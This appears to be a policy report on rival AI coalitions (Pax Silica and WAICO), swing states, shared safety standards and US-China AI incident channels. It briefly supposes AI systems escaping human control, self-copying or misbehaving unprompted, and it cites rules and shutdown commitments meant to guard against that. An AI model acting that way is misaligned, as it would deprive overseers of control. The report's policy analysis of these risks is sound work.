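Most other hedging takes place below the level of membership, where the August draft's test would not detect it.

Indonesia was a founding member of WAICO, according to RRI's *Indonesia Joins 28 Other Nations to Launch Global AI Cooperation Body* (2026), but has not joined Pax Silica. It has nickel and copper to offer. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, told reporters that Indonesia should choose the best system and "should be able to be part of both". Uzbekistan, which has also signed up to WAICO, takes the same view. Bobur Khodjaev, a presidential aide, said in August that American companies had the most advanced chips and models, that Chinese open models were much cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both".

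Singapore is the most important undecided state. It has attracted American AI firms, including Anthropic, which is opening an office there. Chan and Tang reported in October that Singapore was considering joining WAICO. If it joined, Washington would have to decide whether to expel Singapore from Pax Silica, which it helped found.

**India** joined Pax Silica in February, on the last day of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026), written for Carnegie India, attributes part of the attraction to the promise of access to the full range of American AI technology. That promise was a striking change from the Biden administration's rule, which had capped India's chip imports. But Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against a crippling dependence on the United States. Some Indian companies may prefer cheap Chinese hardware. If the Indian government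 excluded Chinese suppliers, Bhandari thinks it would do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment, and not because Washington had asked.

**Saudi Arabia and the UAE** combine American and Chinese technology more openly. In September, the Saudi start-up Humain unveiled a platform that runs on a Chinese company's open model, and Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. The UAE, unlike Saudi Arabia, is in Pax Silica, but Bhandari mentions American concern that it increasingly works with China to develop its AI.

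**The European Union** signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June. France initially opposed signing, which the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) does not mention. The Commission presented the signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty" and linked it to a package of laws meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Germany, Italy and several other EU members have also signed individually, but France has not. It supports the French developer Mistral, whose October model outperforms some advanced Chinese ones. European governments can therefore describe the EU's signature to Washington as alignment and at home as a step towards self-sufficiency.

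**Japan** is among Washington's closest partners on chips and technical standards, but Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, told Chan and Tang that Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

A rule about membership would affect Kazakhstan and perhaps Singapore, but not Saudi Arabia's Chinese platform or Japan's low-risk uses. The October wording on "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives is broad enough that American officials could object to some joint projects, but they would find it hard to justify applying it to a company that downloads a free model.

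### The case that pressure works

A less flattering reading of these cases is that governments complain about a binary choice and then make it. Most states with a strong stake in American chips joined Pax Silica: Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the UAE, India, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Germany. The Netherlands and the UAE held back only at first. Apparently, 24 of the coalition's 25 members have stayed out of WAICO. On this reading, Kazakhstan is an exception because it has unusual minerals and a long border with China.

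In the model, if WAICO were worth only 0.5 to Japan, a 5% risk of losing American access worth 10 would be enough to keep Japan out, even without an open threat from Washington. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that aligning with the United States may be vital for Britain and Germany because they need American data centres and chip deals.

Poorer states that could not afford many Nvidia chips anyway have less to lose if they are denied access to them. China has given official grants or loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to figures from the research group AidData that Chan and Tang cite.

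The pace of WAICO's growth also fits the idea that the draft letter frightened some governments. Eight states joined in the second half of July, and only one more had joined by early November. But the most willing states may have signed first, and many governments would want to see what the organisation did before joining it.

The bigger weakness of this reading is that all 25 known members joined Pax Silica before the letter leaked, and most joined before WAICO existed. They responded to an invitation and whatever private pressure came with it, so their signatures are evidence that American technology is attractive, but not much evidence of whether an ultimatum can make a state give up something it already has. A state that withdrew from WAICO, or dropped an announced plan to join, would be much better evidence. Singapore could become an example of a dropped plan, though if it stayed out,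 its government might never explain why.

Exclusivity is therefore likely to matter most to the small group of states that want a great deal from both sides. Close US allies with little interest in WAICO hardly need to be threatened, and states that buy little from the United States can ignore its threats. The states that might change their behaviour are also the best placed to carry messages between the two sides.

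### How a swing state gains influence

In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics offers a theory of why such states might be useful as well as awkward. Tran calls them technological swing states, middle powers with real technical capacity and enough political flexibility to work with both Washington and Beijing. They cannot force anyone to follow their rules, so their influence comes from their position between the two.

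Even someone with full access to a modern AI model's weights may be unable to trace why it produced a particular answer. Techniques for explaining a model's behaviour mostly construct an account afterwards, and different techniques can give contradictory accounts of the same output. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep secrets. Tran concludes from this that regulators have to rely on procedures such as audits, certification and disclosure rules. Drug regulators similarly approve a medicine on the strength of clinical trials without fully knowing how it works.

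The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims about their AI, and neither government's tests or certificates would reassure the other. A third country with a reputation for careful, honest procedures could be valuable to both as a tester.

Tran identifies three ways in which swing states gain influence, each illustrated by one country.

**Delay and hedging** means putting off commitments that would be hard to reverse. South Korea sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024 but depends on the United States for security. When Washington tightened its chip controls in 2022 and 2023, the South Korean government negotiated waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China without a separate licence for each shipment. The waivers gave the companies time to adjust their investments, but American officials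 could revoke them at their discretion, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might.

**Selective alignment** means cooperating with different partners on different tasks. Singapore's strengths are data centres, undersea cables and regulation, where it can change partners more easily than a country that has built chip factories around one market. In 2019 it published a framework for governing AI, and it has tried to make its certification and audit methods compatible with international standards and Southeast Asian data rules. Foreign companies and governments can then rely on Singapore's procedures without examining a model's internals.

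**Normative intermediation** means changing how other states describe the problem. When India hosted the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from security and precaution towards development and inclusion. India also takes principles it has agreed with the United States, Japan and Australia and adapts them for countries with weaker regulators and different priorities.

Tran acknowledges that the theory's three mechanisms can overlap and that the countries may not have planned any of this, and does not claim that a central position leads directly to influence. The paper leaves out the EU, Indonesia and the UAE, and gives little attention to companies.

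These states also did less than the word "broker" suggests. South Korea won exemptions for its own companies, Singapore wrote rules that others could copy, and India changed the language of summits. In these examples, no swing state tested a Chinese model to Washington's satisfaction or an American one to Beijing's. All three countries have since joined Pax Silica and none has joined WAICO, so if they ever become brokers on safety, they will start out aligned with one side.

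### Carrying safety information between blocs

A state in both coalitions could help with safety in at least three ways. It could bring experts from both sides together, pass on warnings, or test systems itself and share the results. Each task requires more skill and trust than the one before.

Kazakhstan is already trying the first approach. In Shanghai, Tokayev called for common standards for testing and certifying AI systems and a permanent expert platform on regulation, standards and ethics. On 6 November, he and King Abdullah II of Jordan co-hosted a meeting on AI security under the Aqaba Process, a Jordanian security initiative, with Central Asian leaders attending. The Harvard Belfer Center's *Kazakhstan* describes the country's wider foreign policy in similar terms, as that of a "connector" between powers. So far these efforts consist of speeches and meetings, and there is no public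 record of Kazakhstan passing a test result or a warning from one side to the other.

Kazakhstan could plausibly pass on some warnings, because its ministries, schools and engineers use both Chinese and American systems. If a Kazakh agency found that a Chinese model and an American one failed in the same dangerous way, it could tell both developers without revealing anything either government had told it in confidence. Independent testing would be harder, because Kazakhstan has computing power and a new AI law but no established reputation for evaluating frontier models. Singapore would be a more credible tester if it joined WAICO.

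Belonging to both coalitions would not by itself give either country much safety information to pass between them. Neither coalition is known to require its members to test models or report incidents, and developers would not share sensitive results just because a state belonged to both. A country acting as a broker would need permission to share what it learned, and a way to describe a danger without explaining how to reproduce it. American officials might also worry that a country trusted with warnings would pass on technology too, since the same people can share both.

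An ultimatum would remove this possibility before anyone had properly tried it. Under the August draft, Kazakhstan would have to leave one of the two coalitions. The October wording might penalize the most useful kind of double membership. A member that does nothing in Shanghai might pass, while one that sends its best engineers to work with Chinese colleagues on model testing might fail because it would be "substantively engaging".

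Even the threat could make a country less effective as a broker. A government that hopes Washington will overlook its second membership has good reason to keep its officials quiet, but a broker has to be visible enough for people to bring it their problems. Kazakhstan has tried to manage this by staying silent about the letter while holding public events on AI security that neither side can easily object to.

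A state that left WAICO or was expelled from it would lose regular contact between technical staff, who learn over time whose measurements they can rely on. It could still telephone Beijing, Chinese and American officials could still talk to each other directly, and countries in neither coalition could host meetings. Washington could protect contact between technical staff by exempting safety testing and emergency warnings from its criteria for a trusted partner, but it has published no such exemption so far.

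## Whether rival blocs can share safety standards

The term "safety standard" covers methods of measuring a model, company management practices, laws and bans. Rivals could agree on how to measure a model with almost no trust in each other, but agreeing on a ban would require either a great deal of trust or very good inspections. Pressure to choose a bloc might therefore make a shared ban impossible without preventing rivals from sharing measurement methods.

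### From test methods to bans

A test method specifies how to measure what a model can do. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer network in 30% of attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 30%, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 97%, because 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. Both figures are correct, but a government comparing them might think the second laboratory had tested a far more dangerous model. A common method removes this confusion. Rivals need only compatible measurements when each can run the test itself, but they need trust when one side has to rely on a result it cannot reproduce.

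A management standard describes how an organisation should handle risk, including who is responsible, what staff write down and how often they review it. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published in 2023. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it. Buyers in a rival country have to trust the auditor, and they can learn little from the certificate about how a particular model behaves.

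A government can impose legal duties on AI companies, backed by penalties, without trusting its rival, because each state enforces its own law. It may still worry that its companies will fall behind. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them by simulating attacks. International agreement on such duties is rare. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes states' joint commitments on AI as soft law, meaning promises that no court enforces. The one binding AI treaty, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, had no negotiators from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

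A limit bans building certain systems, such as a model that can help design biological weapons. It needs the most trust, because a state that secretly broke it could gain an advantage over one that obeyed.

### How blocs could hinder or help agreement

Rival forums are the most visible danger to shared standards. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the initiative among measures to promote American AI abroad. In July a Chinese government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. The two efforts could use the same methods, but participants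 in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the two countries might split on standards for agents. A developer selling to both sides would then have to test the same product twice, and nobody could compare the results.

A close race could also make governments reluctant to demand tests that take time. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June, American developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order does not directly mention testing. Competition with China is one plausible reason it doesn't require tests, but the administration also dislikes regulation in general.

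Distrust between blocs affects certificates more than testing methods. An American buyer who thinks Beijing wrote a test to suit Chinese companies will ignore a passing result, however careful the laboratory was. The "pro-innovation regulation" language in the AI Opportunity Statement could also give Washington a basis for complaint when a partner adopts strict testing requirements.

Blocs could also make safety standards easier to share. If each bloc settled its own position first, two delegations could negotiate instead of 193, and each bloc could agree to accept the other's tests. Companies would follow two sets of rules instead of dozens. This works only if each bloc's leading power wants common safety rules and its partners will adopt them. So far, neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has published such rules.

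### Where both sides still take part

All 193 UN member states had a seat at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The US government took part at working level, and a White House adviser spoke there about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. In more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' ranking gives China an advantage, because WAICO mainly offers training and technology. It also suggests that many governments will want help with computing power or skills before they take on testing duties. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

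The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from all five UN regions, presented its first report in Geneva. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel can therefore give both blocs a common account of the risks, but not a common test. Some shared vocabulary already exists. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said Chinese AI law uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in international safety reports.

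More technical work goes on in SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC committee. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and the committee held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018. Companies can ignore its standards unless a law or a customer requires them, so members have less at stake and can agree more easily. NIST has adopted an ISO/IEC document's definition of a safe system as one that, under defined conditions, does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. But the definition is so general that each country still has to decide which systems meet it.

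China has been outside the network of national AI safety institutes since ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched it in November 2024. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China set up its own counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025, and there is no public sign that it has joined the network.

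Non-members may have better access to the institutes' testing methods than to their results. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot test that the institutes ran with two software tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot. Both tools are freely available, so a Chinese laboratory could run the same tests without being a member. It would still miss the private discussions in which the institutes compare what went wrong.

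### The Paris Call and the proposals that followed

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The signatories of the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, and create a public repository for those findings. They named the institute network as one way to make results comparable. Developers committed to having the means to shut down models under their control, even during training.

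The AI firms that signed Macron's Paris Call made commitments mostly on test methods and management. They also promised to comply with national authorities' standards, but did not agree on any shared limits. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The first list of governments, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), included Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The declaration remained open to others, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to Stanciuc, although the US Treasury secretary,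 Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

Five of the nine governments (Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom) belong to Pax Silica. They adopted safety commitments that their leading partner, the United States, had not, and there is no public record of Washington objecting. This is modest evidence that coalition members can still make their own choices on safety, at least when the commitments are mild and the forum is not Chinese. It also shows that blocs will not always reduce the number of negotiators, because Washington could not speak for its partners on safety.

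China's absence matters most for open-weight models. The signatories acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but the best open-weight models are Chinese.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible, independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The one-year deadline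 is very ambitious because his proposals include legal duties as well as measurement.

After the Paris meeting, Britain wanted to take international AI norms to the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China and has far fewer members than the UN. But it works by consensus, so either country could block the compact or reduce it to general principles.

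### What Washington and Beijing might accept

The Trump administration opposes international bodies that would govern AI, but it has not ruled out narrower cooperation. At an Atlantic Council event in June, Jacob Helberg said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. He also saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyber threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and in identifying other "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination". He said officials were discussing this but had not decided what to do.

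Washington objects to China's influence as well as to binding rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration supported cooperation among "likeminded nations" but complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It could therefore agree with Japan on how to test a model for hacking ability but refuse to develop the same test with China. Helberg spoke of "other countries" and "other partners" but did not say whether these could include China.

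Beijing publicly says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and presents WAICO as a supplement. WAICO's founding agreement lists global governance and "beneficial, safe and fair" AI among its aims (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). In July China's planning agency also released an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including security governance.

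The discussion participants were unimpressed by WAICO, which some called more an exercise in optics than a set of clear commitments. They disagreed about when Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously. Some thought this would happen only after policymakers saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across most tasks, while others thought recent American models had already begun to change policymakers' minds.

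The US and Chinese governments could both accept voluntary methods for measuring a few concrete dangers, especially cyberattacks. This would not require Washington to submit to an international authority or Beijing to accept a group that excluded it. But neither government has publicly proposed this to the other.

### Which safety research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of safety research where rivals could work together at an acceptable risk. They asked four questions about each area:

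- Would the work make dangerous AI capabilities more advanced everywhere?
- Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Would it reveal secrets about other sensitive technology?
- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw?

They judged two areas easier than the others.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security | Easier |
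| Protocols | Common criteria for companies' safety plans | Governments favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for research | A partner misuses it or tampers with it | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's ability to attack networks | Test methods reveal how to improve the model | Harder |

Verification scored well because it usually confirms a claim that someone has already made. An inspector can check how much computing power a company used without learning how to train a better model. The researchers compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states photographed each other's territory from aircraft, using only sensors of an agreed resolution. But a rival that helps design the checking system could hide a flaw in it and later use it to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the system in public and paying people who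 find flaws.

Protocols mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form, so sharing them reveals little. But governments try to shape standards to favor their own companies. Chinese companies have pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and China has then used them against foreign companies in its own market. Bucknall and colleagues call such misuse the exception and say the main standards bodies still work well.

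Evaluations are harder to share because testers try to find the most a model can do, and the techniques they use may also help a rival improve its own model. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" was one way to get better answers. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives a developer a score to aim for. Tests for false or biased content carry much less risk.

The Paris signatories and Guterres both emphasized evaluation in recent diplomacy, but according to the study, it is one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. Close partners can cooperate on it, as American and British institutes did when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The United States and China might do better to start with verification and protocols, and to share evaluation methods only for less sensitive abilities.

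The study is a reasoned judgement, not an experiment. It does not compare the benefits of work in each area, so the safest areas may not be the most useful ones. Methods for checking computing power are also immature. But Bucknall and colleagues found that China had been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, even though most of the Americans' papers have no foreign co-author. Scientists therefore kept some contact while their governments restricted chips.

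### Membership and domestic rules

If Pax Silica pulled its members towards light regulation, their domestic rules should look alike. As a rough test, we can use the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, who examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, as of 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.

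Eleven of the 20 belong to Pax Silica, and their rules range from binding law to an unpassed bill.

| Jurisdiction | Known coalition | Domestic rules on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Pax Silica | Binding law in all four areas |
| South Korea | Pax Silica | Binding duties to assess and manage risk |
| Japan | Pax Silica | Provisions in all four areas, none binding |
| Singapore | Pax Silica | Detailed test methods, none compulsory |
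| Chile | Pax Silica | A bill that has not passed |
| Brazil | WAICO | Some binding rules for courts and elections; a broader bill pending |
| Kenya | None | Provisions in all four areas, none binding |
| South Africa | None | Nothing within the study's scope |

Membership of Pax Silica is a poor guide to how a government regulates AI. The mapping cannot show whether WAICO members differ, because Brazil is the only one known to be in the sample. WAICO's founders include ten African countries that AsiaOne did not name, so Kenya or South Africa could be among them. Most of the rules are also older than both coalitions, so membership could not have caused them. Chile's bill, for instance, was struggling before Chile joined Pax Silica. The EU postponed some of its AI Act's duties by 16 months this summer, but there is no evidence that Pax Silica was the reason.

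Membership in Pax Silica has not produced common rules either. Schwab and colleagues found four versions of a rule against losing control of an AI system within the bloc, each with a different threshold. Emirati ethics guidelines rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales, Australia, asks for limits on self-copying and a way to switch systems off immediately. Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, while an EU code sets out when developers should not proceed.

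The mapping suggests that much of the difficulty has little to do with blocs. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of 136 provisions on testing and checking, 90 let organisations assess themselves, and most of those that require safety tests do not define what counts as passing. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that only the EU legally requires developers to test their models, but in their discussion of testing they also count a South Korean article as such a requirement. The sample is not random, and it leaves out military rules, where rivalry is probably strongest.

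### Nuclear treaties and joint science under CoCom

A state can withhold technology from a rival and still agree with it on safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades. In 1967, while CoCom was restricting sales to the Soviet bloc, the two governments submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament.

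From 1975, American and Soviet officials also met in the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for nuclear exports to other countries. The group included several CoCom members, which continued to withhold nuclear goods from the Soviet Union while working with it to control what third countries could buy.

The blocs also cooperated on science. In 1972 scientific organisations from 12 countries, seven of them CoCom members, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, with a Soviet chairman and an American director. Researchers from both sides worked on energy, food and pollution, and their acid rain model later gave European negotiators common figures to bargain over.

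Some projects were closer to the military. Bucknall and colleagues mention that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two countries later worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

Several conditions made all this easier, and AI has only some of them.

The United States and the Soviet Union both feared the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their own. American and Chinese leaders may likewise fear that criminals will obtain powerful AI models or that AI systems will escape human control. However, a rule against spreading such models would disadvantage China more, because its companies release the best open-weight ones. A limit on what either country may build would be even harder to agree on, since it would restrict both rivals.

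Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and visit reactors. AI inspectors could similarly count chips and find large data centres, but when someone copies a model, nothing goes missing for inspectors to detect. Researchers can also propose a ban on a dangerous ability more easily than they can define the threshold at which a model has it. None of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found sets such a threshold.

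The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) avoided secrets by studying civilian subjects and having scientific bodies, rather than governments, as members. AI researchers could take the same approach to test reliability or common terms, but not to the most dangerous abilities. IIASA was still vulnerable to politics. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration ended US government support and the National Academy of Sciences withdrew, although another American academy took its place and the institute survived.

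The timescales also differ. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect more than eight years after a 1961 UN resolution called for one. Guterres wants a framework for AI within one year, and models will change a great deal even in that time.

The Cold War record is good evidence that countries can share safety rules despite export controls. It is weaker evidence about exclusive blocs, because CoCom never asked its members to stay out of organisations that included the Soviet Union. British and West German scientists could work with Soviet colleagues at IIASA without endangering their countries' place in CoCom. Under the State Department's October wording, Pax Silica members have no assurance that they can take part in joint work in WAICO without endangering their own membership.

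## Whether AI incidents can be reported across blocs

Rivals can agree on a test method once and then work separately. Reporting incidents is harder because one side has to volunteer bad news, often within hours and before it understands what went wrong. In September 2026, about six weeks after the State Department's draft letter leaked, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. By early December, neither government was known to have announced that the channel was working.

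### Four kinds of report

The phrase "incident reporting" covers four practices:

- **Public databases** collect incidents that have already come to light, mostly from news stories. The OECD, a club of mainly rich democracies, runs one, and volunteers run another called the AI Incident Database. People in either bloc can read them, but they learn only what journalists have found out.
- **Mandatory reports** go from a company to its own regulator, with a penalty for silence. They can contain private technical detail, which the regulator usually keeps confidential.
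- **Confidential sharing among allies** lets governments compare details that they would not publish, such as how someone got past a model's safeguards.
- **Urgent alerts between rivals** can be very short. A government might say only that a system in its country has misbehaved, that nobody ordered it to, and what the other side should watch for. The alert has to arrive quickly and the recipient has to believe it.

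Alerts between rival governments depend on more ordinary kinds of reporting, because a government cannot warn a rival about an accident that its own companies have kept from it.

### What companies have to report now

| Rules | Who reports what | To whom | How fast | Does anything cross the US-China line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD common framework | Anyone, any AI incident, voluntarily | No fixed recipient | No deadline | Only what becomes public |
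| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers, serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Developers from both countries may have to report to Brussels |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Providers, serious incidents | National authorities | 2 to 15 days | As above, to an EU member state |
| California | Frontier developers, critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
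| China | Network operators, cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace regulators, or police and sector regulators | 1 to 4 hours for the more serious cases | No |

The OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in February 2025 to make reports from different countries comparable. The framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it, covering details such as what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved. China is not an OECD member, but its regulators could still use the framework.

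The EU imposes the broadest reporting duties. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines for the most powerful models: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The EU has postponed its main obligations for high-risk systems, so those rules matter less for now. A Chinese company that offers a sufficiently powerful model in Europe has the same duty to report as an American one, so the AI Office could receive reports from both. But under the AI Act, officials may share confidential reports only with foreign regulators that have signed an agreement to protect them.

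The US federal government does not impose a general duty on AI developers to report incidents. According to Tanner and colleagues, Trump's June executive order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies can voluntarily coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. California's reporting law, in force since January 2026, covers several categories of incident only if somebody has died or been injured. New York has passed a law with a 72-hour reporting limit, due to take effect in January 2027. An emergency office in California might therefore hear of an accident before anyone in Washington does. California's law allows the office to pass reports on to the federal government but does not require it to.

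China sets the shortest reporting deadlines. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a relatively serious cyber incident, and most other operators have four. These rules cover AI only where it harms a network or its data. A 2021 rule matters more for sharing warnings, because it forbids people to give details of an undisclosed software flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's own supplier.

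Allies have discussed sharing incident reports more than they have set up ways to do it. Tanner and colleagues report that incident sharing was one of the main AI subjects at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, but they mention no resulting duty to report. The leaders' texts did not refer to the G7's Hiroshima process, under which companies describe how they manage AI risks, although officials had updated its reporting framework in May. China did not take part in the summit. Brazil attended as a guest and became a founding member of WAICO a month later. In November the signatories of the Paris Call, which included neither the United States nor China, promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline.

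### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had tried official talks on AI once before. They agreed to hold them in November 2023 and met in Geneva six months later, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Part of the trouble was who attended. The White House and the State Department sent technology specialists, while the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. The Geopolitechs newsletter's *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to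 steady the whole relationship, as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

That channel lapsed when the administration in Washington changed. More than two years passed without an official dialogue, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds remarkable given the growing number of incidents with frontier systems. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said afterwards that the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to work together.

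Expectations for the first meeting between the US and China were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. But on 20 September in Manhattan, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the proposed trigger as an incident that could threaten national security. American officials kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

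China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue between China and the United States took place under their economic and trade consultations, then in their eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This was an unusual setting for a safety negotiation. Trade officials meet often, so AI gets regular attention, but a collapse of the tariff talks could end the AI dialogue too.

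Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 26 September Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House had published nearly the same text the day before. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, and the main difference is that the American one mentions "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

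The United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. On 10 November, Bessent told a gala in New York that it would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable, or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent also wanted to discuss checks on models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither topic.

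The fullest statement of Chinese thinking is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account that is linked to state television and had spoken to people close to the negotiations. It calls for China and the United States to define a "major risk" and decide which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share, with some constraint on a government that fails to report. The agenda is sensible and more demanding than anything Washington has proposed in public. The article also calls for other countries to have a voice. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first and build trust while the federal government caught up.

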